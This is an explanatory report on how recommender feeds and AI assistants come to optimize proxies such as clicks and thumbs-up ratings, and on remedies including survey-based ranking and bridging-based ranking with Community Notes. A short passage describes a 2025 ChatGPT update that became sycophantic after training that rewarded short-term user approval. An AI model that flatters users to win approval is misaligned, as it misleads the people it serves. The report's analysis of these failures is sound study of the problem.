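# Remedies for proxy optimization in recommender systems and AI assistants

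## How products come to be optimized for a proxy, and where the process can be changed

A recommender system is software that selects items such as posts, videos or songs from a large pool and ranks them for each user. Recommender systems produce the feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X, and the suggested videos on YouTube. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT composes answers rather than selecting them, but its developer tunes it in much the same way, by trying variants and keeping those that score well. Companies want both kinds of product to be good for the people who use them, but finding that out directly takes months, so they tune for things they can count within days, such as clicks, comments, minutes watched and thumbs-up ratings. These are proxy metrics, which are countable stand-ins for the outcome the company cares about.

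Optimizing for a proxy works as long as the proxy and the intended outcome rise together. When the proxy rises without the outcome, users get clickbait, feeds full of quarrels, and chatbots that flatter them. Moderation removes or hides the worst items one by one. Other remedies act earlier, by changing the process that promoted those items.

### The loop behind a feed

The process begins when a user clicks, likes, replies or lingers on a video, and the platform logs the action and the item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) calls any such action engagement. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms, and it combines the participants' experience with published studies and leaked Facebook documents.

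Engineers use the log to train models that predict how likely a user is to take each action on an item. They write these predictions as pClick, pLike, pComment and so on. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), an essay by the workshop paper's first author, says the most useful inputs are often simple: how often the user engaged with similar items before, and how often other users engaged with this one. X makes the predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

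A value function then turns the predictions into one number per item. Its core is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p(action 1) + w₂ × p(action 2) + …

X publishes its weights, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed those of August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and about 20 for a share by copied link. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not a count of past actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty such predictions and uses this distinction to reject a popular claim that one report against a post cancels 468 likes. The two weights do have that ratio (234 to 0.5), but reports are far rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight for its tiny predicted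 probability to have a noticeable effect.

X also changes the weights. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, when a like counted 0.708. X also adjusts the total after adding up the weighted predictions. For instance, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of the second and third posts by the same author.

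The feed shows the top-scoring items, users react, and the system logs their reactions. People run a slower loop around this automatic one. An engineer proposes a new predictor or a different weight, an A/B test gives the changed feed to randomly chosen users, and the company ships the change if the team's metric goes up. A team that tries a hundred changes and keeps the twenty that raised the number of comments has also optimized for comments, even if nobody included comments in the scoring formula.

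Companies keep ranking feeds by engagement because it increases use. From experiments that compare engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long run and time spent by 10% or more.

### Two posts and a weight

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Let the value function be

score = pLike + 10 × pComment

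and let two posts compete for the top of a feed. One is a useful guide, which this user will like with probability 0.10 and comment on with probability 0.01. The other is a quarrel, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05. The guide scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the quarrel 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so the quarrel goes first, although the user is twice as likely to like the guide.

Suppose the platform also asks some users whether such posts were worth their time, and trains a model to predict their answers. Predicted approval is 0.7 for the guide and 0.3 for the quarrel. With a weight w on approval, the guide scores 0.20 + 0.7w and the quarrel 0.55 + 0.3w. The guide ranks higher when 0.4w exceeds 0.35, which means w must be above 0.875. Below that value, the survey term doesn't change the order of this pair. An engineer could get the same reversal without a survey by cutting the weight on comments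 from 10 to below 1.25, but that would also demote friendly conversations.

The ten-to-one ratio is realistic, since it matches the ratio of X's weights for a reply and a like in August 2026. X had the same problem. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as writing that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". X responded by raising the weight on replies for some posts. In July, Bier explained that the ranking lacked data on which users follow each other, so reply sections had filled with strangers and felt "more like a battleground" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). He later described a "15x boost" for friends' posts. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5 when the two users follow each other, which is a fourfold increase.

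In the example, this change would raise the weight on comments from 10 to 40 for a friend's posts. A friend's guide would then score 0.50 and a friend's quarrel 2.05. The fix assumes that people reply to friends for better reasons than they reply to strangers, but it doesn't distinguish angry replies from warm ones.

### Four levels at which a metric can be the objective

The weights in a value function are only one place where a company can be said to maximize something. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four.

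| Level | What the company does with the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Sets it as an aggregate goal for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
| Holdback objective | Sets it as a team goal over 6 to 12 months and measures it against a holdout group, users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
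| Launch objective | Uses it to decide whether a change ships, after a test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value function objective | Gives it a weight in the ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Much public argument about feeds confuses these levels. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that Instagram's ranking aims to give users value, not to keep them on the app for as long as possible. Critics point to feeds that plainly reward engagement. Both can be right, since a company may sincerely hold value to users as its goal at the top and still ship whatever raises clicks over two weeks.

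According to Cunningham, leaders care most about long-run retention (whether users keep coming back) and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. But teams often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, which makes it hard to see which one decisions are based on.

A company also can't just compute the weights that would maximize retention. It could find them through experiments, but it would need many large, long ones, so in practice platforms test only a small fraction of the possible settings. Estimates from existing logs are more precise but biased, because users and sessions that differ in engagement also differ in ways the logs don't capture. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the industry has no agreed method for finding these weights.

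### Goodhart's law, and four things that are not the same

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. In a feed, selection alone causes part of this loss. Comments and usefulness may well be correlated across all posts, but a ranking picks the posts with the most predicted comments, and what distinguishes those posts may be provocation. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with this. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 percent, users rated fewer as "good for the world" and more as "bad for the world" than average. Cunningham compares engagement to the look of an apple. If shops sold apples by looks alone, the apples would be handsome and bland. Engagement is a fair guide to the quality of a joke or a picture, which people can judge on the spot, but a poor guide to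 the quality of a factual claim.

The rest of the loss comes from the people who supply the items. In a small model by Cunningham, honest publishers run the most clickable of their true headlines, while dishonest publishers run their most clickable headlines whether or not they are true. The most clicked headlines are therefore disproportionately false. Readers learn to discount headlines that sound too good, but they cannot perfectly tell true from false, so the pattern persists. Facebook found a similar problem in 2019, when it learned that operators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based groups and pages. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

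Evidence of this kind can mislead if a ranking already penalizes low quality, because a low-quality item then reaches users only when its predicted engagement is high. Among the items people see, engagement and quality will look negatively related even if they are unrelated in the full pool. The workshop participants knew this and still judged the negative relationship to be real and often large, though not universal.

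Engagement is an action on one item at one moment, while retention is whether a user keeps coming back over weeks or months. Satisfaction is how users rate the product as a whole when asked, and well-being is how their lives are going, which any app affects only in part. A product change can improve one of these without improving another. When YouTube moved in 2012 from maximizing clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell in the short run and retention rose in the long run. Facebook's 2018 shift toward "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They caution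 that this does not prove feeds have no such effects, because experiments on individual users do not capture, for example, how publishers respond when the ranking changes for everyone.

The distinctions matter even to a company that wants nothing but retention. Cunningham treats an item's retentiveness r (how much seeing it adds to a user's later use), its predicted engagement e and its quality q as jointly normal variables. With each scaled to unit variance, the best estimate of retentiveness is

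E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) q] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ and ρ_q are the covariances of engagement and quality with retentiveness, and γ is their covariance with each other. If ρₑ and ρ_q are positive and γ is negative, which is how Cunningham reads the evidence, both terms deserve a positive weight. Quality deserves more than it would if it were unrelated to engagement. So self-interest alone should lead a platform to demote clickbait.

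According to Cunningham, demoting abuse and hyper-partisan politics often lowers retention, so platforms that do it are often acting against their own interest. A better proxy for retention therefore corrects failures that drive users away, but doesn't give platforms a reason to demote abusive or hyper-partisan content that keeps users coming back.

### The same loop in an assistant

The stages of developing an assistant correspond closely to those of building a feed, although there is no pool of posts to sort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model trained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the answers receive ratings based on a set of reward signals,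 and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the assistant's behavior, as the weights in a value function shape a feed.

Before deciding whether to launch a model, OpenAI runs test sets that it treats "as a proxy" for usefulness, has experts try the model by hand, checks safety, and finally runs an A/B test with a small number of users. In the A/B test, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The same metric can therefore be an objective both in training and at launch, as user approval was for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which turned out markedly sycophantic. The company's first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus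 on short-term feedback.

Two differences between feeds and assistants affect which remedies carry over from one to the other. First, a feed's ranking weights are stored in a configuration file, so changing one can reorder the next feed a user loads. An assistant's reward weights act through training, so their effects stay in the model until the developer retrains or replaces it, although added instructions can mask some of them. Second, a feed's content comes from outside authors, who must discover what the ranking rewards before they can adapt to it, whereas training directly changes what an assistant writes.

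### Where each remedy enters

Some remedies change the signal. A platform can add survey answers or quality ratings to what its models predict, and an assistant's developer can add a reward signal for accuracy. The added signal is the term with weight w in the two-post example. The outer loop can weaken it. If teams still decide what to launch based on comments, a series of successful launches can gradually reduce the new term's influence without anyone deciding to drop it.

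Developers can change the ranking rule using data already in the log. Examples include X's boost for mutual follows, chronological feeds, and bridging-based ranking, which favors items approved by people who usually disagree. Developers can also keep the proxy but optimize for it less strongly, for example by ending training early or by giving no further credit beyond a set level. If the comment term in the example could contribute at most 0.12, the guide would rank higher, with a score of 0.20 against 0.17.

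Companies can change how they measure the effects of product updates without changing the formula, and this affects which updates ship. Keeping a holdout group for a year can show that an update that looked like a gain in a two-week test was a loss. Interface limits, such as hidden like counts, break reminders and time caps, influence users' behavior before the system logs it.

Outsiders can influence the company through audits, researchers' access to data and mandated disclosure. Their influence depends on how much of the loop they can see. X's published code includes the weights and, since the early December release, a check for posts that fish for replies, which are supposed to get no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch controlling it is not in the public code.

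## Ranking by what users say they value

In the two-post example, predicted approval was 0.7 for the guide and 0.3 for the quarrel. A platform can only get such numbers by asking people, usually through item-level surveys, in which users answer a question about one specific item. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

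People often do things they would rather not do. This is the case for asking users what they value, even though surveys interrupt them and platforms already have vast records of their behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who finds the bowl of potato chips empty. The host concludes that the guests want more, but the guests hope the bowl will go away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right. The platform in the paper's model wants only to make users happy, so any failure comes from misreading behavior, not greed.

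The model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to leave. The authors count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's benefit. It depends on four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested
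- W, what the same time would be worth away from the platform
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the authors call moreishness

The part of a visit that the reflective self wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the impulsive self may keep scrolling, for p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each of these costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

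expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, using the invented values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
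| 0.833 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

To a platform that tracks only the length of visits, the rise from 10 items to 15 looks like steady progress until the user quits "cold turkey". The longest visits bring no benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. But if p stays at 0 and q rises to 14/15, visits also reach 15 items, and the benefit is 7.5. The platform can't tell from the length of visits alone which case it is in.

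Content that is harder to stop consuming can also be more valuable, in which case extra use helps up to a point and then hurts. Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when users aren't acting on impulse. Raghavan (2022), in a summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial, who might solve the problem in minutes with one clear video but would spend more time watching a series of confusing ones and benefit less.

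This model is theoretical, so it shows that behavior can mislead but not how often it does. It also assumes that users can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them. Surveys are meant to consult the reflective self, but someone who answers one in the middle of a feed may also be acting on impulse.

### From one question to a ranking term

The platform first chooses impressions at random, where an impression is one showing of an item to one user. Random choice matters because a small share of users produces most of the engagement, and some users report or block posts strategically. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Meta that can appear after any recommended video, even one the user skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey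 at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that can appear only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that users have seen enough to judge the video, but it collects no answers about videos they reject at once.

Li and colleagues survey users with a single question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and accept "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" as answers. They show the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a response, which works out to fewer than one response per 10,000 views.

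People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so the platform has to correct for nonresponse. Suppose daily users answer 4% of the surveys they see and occasional users 1%. Uncorrected, daily users' tastes would count four times too much. The usual fix is to weight each answer by one over the probability of getting it, here 25 for a daily user and 100 for an occasional one. Bakhshi and colleagues estimate these probabilities from age, region, time on the platform and activity. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Google researchers, addresses the same bias in a large recommender that combines predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement. Weighting only corrects for differences the platform can observe. If annoyed users dismiss surveys more often than contented users of the same age, region and activity, the satisfaction estimates will still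 be too high.

Bakhshi and colleagues then train a model to predict survey answers for all users. They count "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" answers as no, and drop neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs include the main system's predictions of likes and other actions, the user's history and the video's topic. The survey supplements engagement data by helping the platform learn which patterns of engagement go with a good answer. Two videos with identical inputs get the same prediction, even if users would rate them very differently.

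Finally, the prediction enters the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues leave most scores alone and adjust only the extremes. With p̂ as the predicted probability of a favorable answer, the rule is

- if p̂ is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α
- if p̂ is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p̂), where β is between 0 and 1
- otherwise, change nothing

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the positive predictions above it are correct, and the lower threshold so that 60% of the negative predictions below it are correct. This rule would not reverse the order of the two posts from the earlier example. The guide, at 0.7, gets no boost. The quarrel, at 0.3, loses less than 0.08 from its score of 0.55 and stays well ahead of the guide's 0.20. Real scores are on a different scale, but the rule is clearly cautious.

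Li and colleagues train the ranking model itself on survey answers instead of adding a term to the score. Their main difficulty is that billions of clicks drown out a few survey responses, so they give the survey data separate parameters that clicks cannot overwrite. They also add a training objective that pushes the main model to score videos people found satisfying above those they didn't. The objective is adapted from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

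### What changed when platforms did this

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels, the company's short-video feed. The survey asks users "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta had been using rules of thumb to infer interests from behavior, but the survey answers showed that only 48.3% of the videos those rules picked as matches really were. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. More than a third of its picks are still wrong, but ranking can benefit because they are right more often than the old rules' picks.

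Bakhshi and colleagues developed a survey question about how likely users are "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers to it in 18 countries, along with 58,872 answers about whether content matched users' interests and 76,263 to "Was this video worth your time?" They tested whether each question helped predict if a user would come back the next day. A model without survey answers was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

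Facebook had tried related methods earlier, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In 2020 it added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to the ranking of political content. In 2022 it trained a model to predict dislikes, using taps on the small X in the corner of a post. The table gives the results of these tests and the Kuaishou test.

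| Signal added to the ranking | Test | Effect on answers and content | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with interests (Meta) | Over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, rule violations −0.34% | Engagement +5.2% |
| Intention to return (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" feedback −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03%, like rate +0.17% |
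| Satisfaction (Li and colleagues) | 7 days, two versions of the feed | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| "Worth your time", political posts (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 days | Views of misinformation −12% | — |
| Predicted dislikes (Cunningham and colleagues) | — | "Worth your time" +3.3%, viral inflammatory content −8% to −10% | — |

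Use rose in all three tests that reported it. This is notable because in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several platforms had told them that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. But the gain in sessions in the 14-day test was tiny, with a margin of error (±0.026) almost as large as the effect. Companies also tend to launch changes that raise use and to write about changes they launched, so a survey that improved feeds but lowered use would be unlikely to appear in a table like this one.

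A rise in ratings is also weak evidence when the ranking was trained on the same question. The two Facebook tests are more informative because they also measured outcomes the ranking was not trained on. The dislike model was trained on taps on the X, and users then gave better answers to other questions, including whether posts helped them understand political issues (+3.9%). In the "worth your time" test, users saw less misinformation, although nobody had asked them about it.

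### Weak predictions and flexible questions

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with survey answers at about 0.2, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If an item's prediction is two standard deviations above average, its expected answer is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Such predictions can still improve a feed over thousands of rankings, but they are a poor guide to how one person will judge one post. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others, for example cats and politics, so a model that predicts well on average can still predict poorly where accuracy matters most.

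Users' answers depend on the wording of the question. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, or between asking whether you like it and whether it is good for the world. Five-point scales are also a problem because most people choose 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice the answers don't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube dealt with this by using mostly superlatives as options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

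This sensitivity gives companies freedom to choose a question that suits them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to find misinformation, but it means the company has decided what to demote and is using the survey to legitimize the decision.

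It's also unclear how closely users' answers should agree with their behavior. Users who said they were dissatisfied with a video also watched and liked it less than usual, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the answers are valid. Bakhshi and colleagues instead stress that the answers they collected overlap little with engagement. Some agreement is reassuring, but if clicks could predict the answers, there would be little reason to interrupt users with the question.

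### What happens to politics when users choose

Platform tests have added a modest survey term to rankings otherwise based on engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) examined what would happen if stated preferences alone decided the order. The study covered 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

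Overall, readers liked the engagement-based selection of tweets slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-based selection's tweets were also angrier (0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

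The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, scoring each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten highest. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the engagement-based one. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about either group did not differ significantly between the two timelines. People seem to dislike political hostility mainly when it is aimed at them, so ranking by stated preferences can make a feed more agreeable without making it fairer.

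The ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by engagement. A platform has a far larger pool and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. The increase in posts from users' own side may also be avoidable. Many tweets tied on the three-point scale, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favored tweets without hostility toward the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. By breaking ties this way, a platform could reduce hostility without overriding users' stated preferences.

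A deeper limit of item-level surveys is that people also care about a feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged feeds by their balance and diversity of perspectives, not just post by post. Someone might approve of each of ten articles from the same political camp and still object to a feed made up of them. Item-level surveys cannot detect that objection because they cover each article separately.

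### Ranking by declared values

Another option is to ask people once what matters to them in life and compare each post with their answers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this for 715 American users of X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a standard psychological inventory of 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and labeled the values that posts expressed. According to 404 Media, posts from the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values.

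Replies seem to explain the mismatch. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the study could not establish. Because the study was observational, it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch, but X's own account of its reply predictor is consistent with that explanation. The data are from September and October 2024, well before X increased the boost for friends' posts.

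Members of the same group have also built a feed that uses values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label the values in each post. Users say how much they want to see of each value, through a questionnaire or sliders, and the system ranks posts by the weighted labels. The researchers compared 188 of these feeds with the original order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

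In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people tried to tell which of two unlabeled versions of their feed followed their values. They were right 72.6% of the time with one value active and 61.5% with several, compared with 50% for guessing. People can evidently notice what the sliders do, but that doesn't show they are better off with the resulting feed. The method also relies on the language model's reading of each post instead of the user's, and it could make the problem of agreeable feeds worse. Epstein himself called the prospect of "value echo chambers" a "very scary and dark reality".

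### Whether return visits measure benefit

Bakhshi and colleagues judged their question by how well it predicted return visits, which are a form of use. In the model of inconsistent preferences, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows only that the expected benefit is not negative. In the numerical example, the user comes back at every level of moreishness up to 5/6, while the benefit of a visit falls from 5 to 0. A platform that optimizes for return visits therefore has a reason to stop raising moreishness before users quit, but no reason to lower it to the level where they benefit most. Real return visits may be even weaker evidence of benefit, since people also open apps out of habit.

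The comparison of questions gives some support to this worry. "Was this video worth your time?" is more directly about benefit than a question about returning, but it did not improve predictions of next-day visits. A company that chose its survey by predictive power would have dropped it. However, the two kinds of answer correlated at 0.63 when averaged by user and type of content, so they overlap considerably.

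*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a more encouraging experiment, which compared recommendations based on what people actually want to consume with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People clicked on the ideal recommendations less and enjoyed them less, but felt their time was better spent and were more inclined to use the service again. Asking about future use can therefore reveal a benefit that clicks don't measure. However, what people intend in an experiment may differ from what they do the next day, which is what Meta tested.

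Bakhshi and colleagues have become more careful in their claims. In their 2025 preprint, they faulted engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the published version, they refer only to "future return to the platform" and add that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". The drop in reported content and "not interested" feedback suggests that users benefited from the change. It would be more telling to see what Meta does with a change that makes people more likely to call videos worth their time but less likely to come back. Neither of its two accounts describes such a case.

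## Ranking by approval from people who usually disagree

In the Twitter study, ranking by each reader's stated preferences did little to reduce attacks on the other side, whose preferences did not affect that reader's feed. Bridging-based ranking counts both sides' reactions, so a post that both sides quite like ranks above one that one side loves and the other hates.

The researcher Aviv Ovadya made the case for this approach, called bridging, in the Ash Center policy brief *Bridging-Based Ranking*. Platforms distribute attention, which people can turn into money and power, so a ranking that favors quarrels also affects which politicians and journalists succeed. Ovadya argues that the usual alternatives don't solve this. Chronological feeds favor whoever posts most, and letting users choose another company's ranking still rewards divisive authors unless that ranking includes bridging. Critics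 question whether a platform has any right to decide that agreement deserves attention. Ovadya proposes letting the affected public decide what rankings should reward.

### Ways to detect agreement

The simplest method, which Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls diverse approval, counts reactions separately for each group. Suppose 30% of readers on the left and 2% on the right like one post, while 12% of each side like another. If the sides are equally large, the first post has the higher overall rate, 16% against 12%. Ranking by the lower of each post's two rates puts the second post first, 12% against 2%.

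Few users tell a platform their politics, so it has to infer who belongs to which group. Facebook's World2Vec model turns each user's social network and past interactions into a list of numbers, and users with similar lists can be treated as one group. In 2020 an internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those with a uniform one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the signs of quality included more respectful and helpful language and less engagement with bullying. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), citing leaked documents, reports that users also perceived comments with diverse approval as healthier, and that ranking changes based on diverse approval raised comment views by 0.69%. This increase suggests that bridging need not reduce use, though it doesn't prove that conversations improved.

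A platform can also judge the text itself. Jigsaw, a Google unit, offers classifiers that score comments for qualities such as curiosity, nuance and personal stories. These work on comments nobody has read yet and need no user data, but they measure features that tend to go with approval rather than approval itself. A language model can instead predict whether both sides would value a post, as in one of the rankings tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

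Other systems learn people's viewpoints from their votes. Polis, a tool for public consultations, groups participants with similar opinions into clusters and promotes statements that win agreement across the clusters. Researchers have also applied bridging to people's ratings of AI systems' answers. The largest deployment is Community Notes on X, which places raters and notes on a continuous scale instead of in clusters.

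### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors to Community Notes write short corrections or additions to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if it scores high enough. The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first, a note needed 84% helpful ratings to be shown. Under that rule, the larger political side could publish its own notes and block those of its opponents.

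Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean
- iᵤ, the rater's intercept, measures how lenient the rater is
- iₙ, the note's intercept, measures how helpful raters find the note after allowing for viewpoint and leniency
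- fᵤ and fₙ, the factors, place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints

If a rater and a note have factors of the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The software has no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, by minimizing

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

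summed over all ratings. The last two terms are penalties on large values, a technique called regularization. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, the software explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high intercept only if people with different factors rate it well.

A small example without the penalties shows the effect. Let the overall mean be 0.4, let all raters be equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and let 90 raters have a factor of +1 and 10 a factor of −1. Note A gets 1 from all 90 and 0 from all 10. Note B gets an average of 0.9 from each side. For note A, the model has to satisfy

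0.4 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.4 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

Adding the equations gives 0.8 + 2iₙ = 1, so iₙ is 0.1 and fₙ is 0.5. For note B, both sides of the scale give 0.9, so fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.5.

| Note | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | Factor | Intercept | Shown at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

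The old rule would have published both notes. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that the threshold of 0.40 was still in force in November 2026, along with a requirement that the note's factor lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A fails that requirement too. The 2022 version labeled notes with an intercept of −0.08 or less "not helpful" and those between −0.08 and 0.40 "needs more ratings".

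That version also fitted the model twice. After the first round, it dropped contributors who had written poorly rated notes and raters whose ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time. Only ratings made before a note had a public label counted toward the 66%, so raters could not pass by copying the label. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

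### Why most notes never appear

Restoring the penalties makes the threshold a test of quantity as well as quality. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on a note's intercept works like about nine extra ratings with no helpfulness in them. If k people have rated the note, and r̄ is the average part of their ratings that the mean, leniency and viewpoint don't explain, then

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Note B has an r̄ of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40. With 20 ratings and the same r̄, its intercept would be only 0.35. Even a supportive rating can move a note further from publication. Each rating raises the total the note needs by 0.40, so one that exceeds the prediction by only 0.2 increases the shortfall by 0.2.

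Many notes never collect enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main model's other requirements and found that about a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

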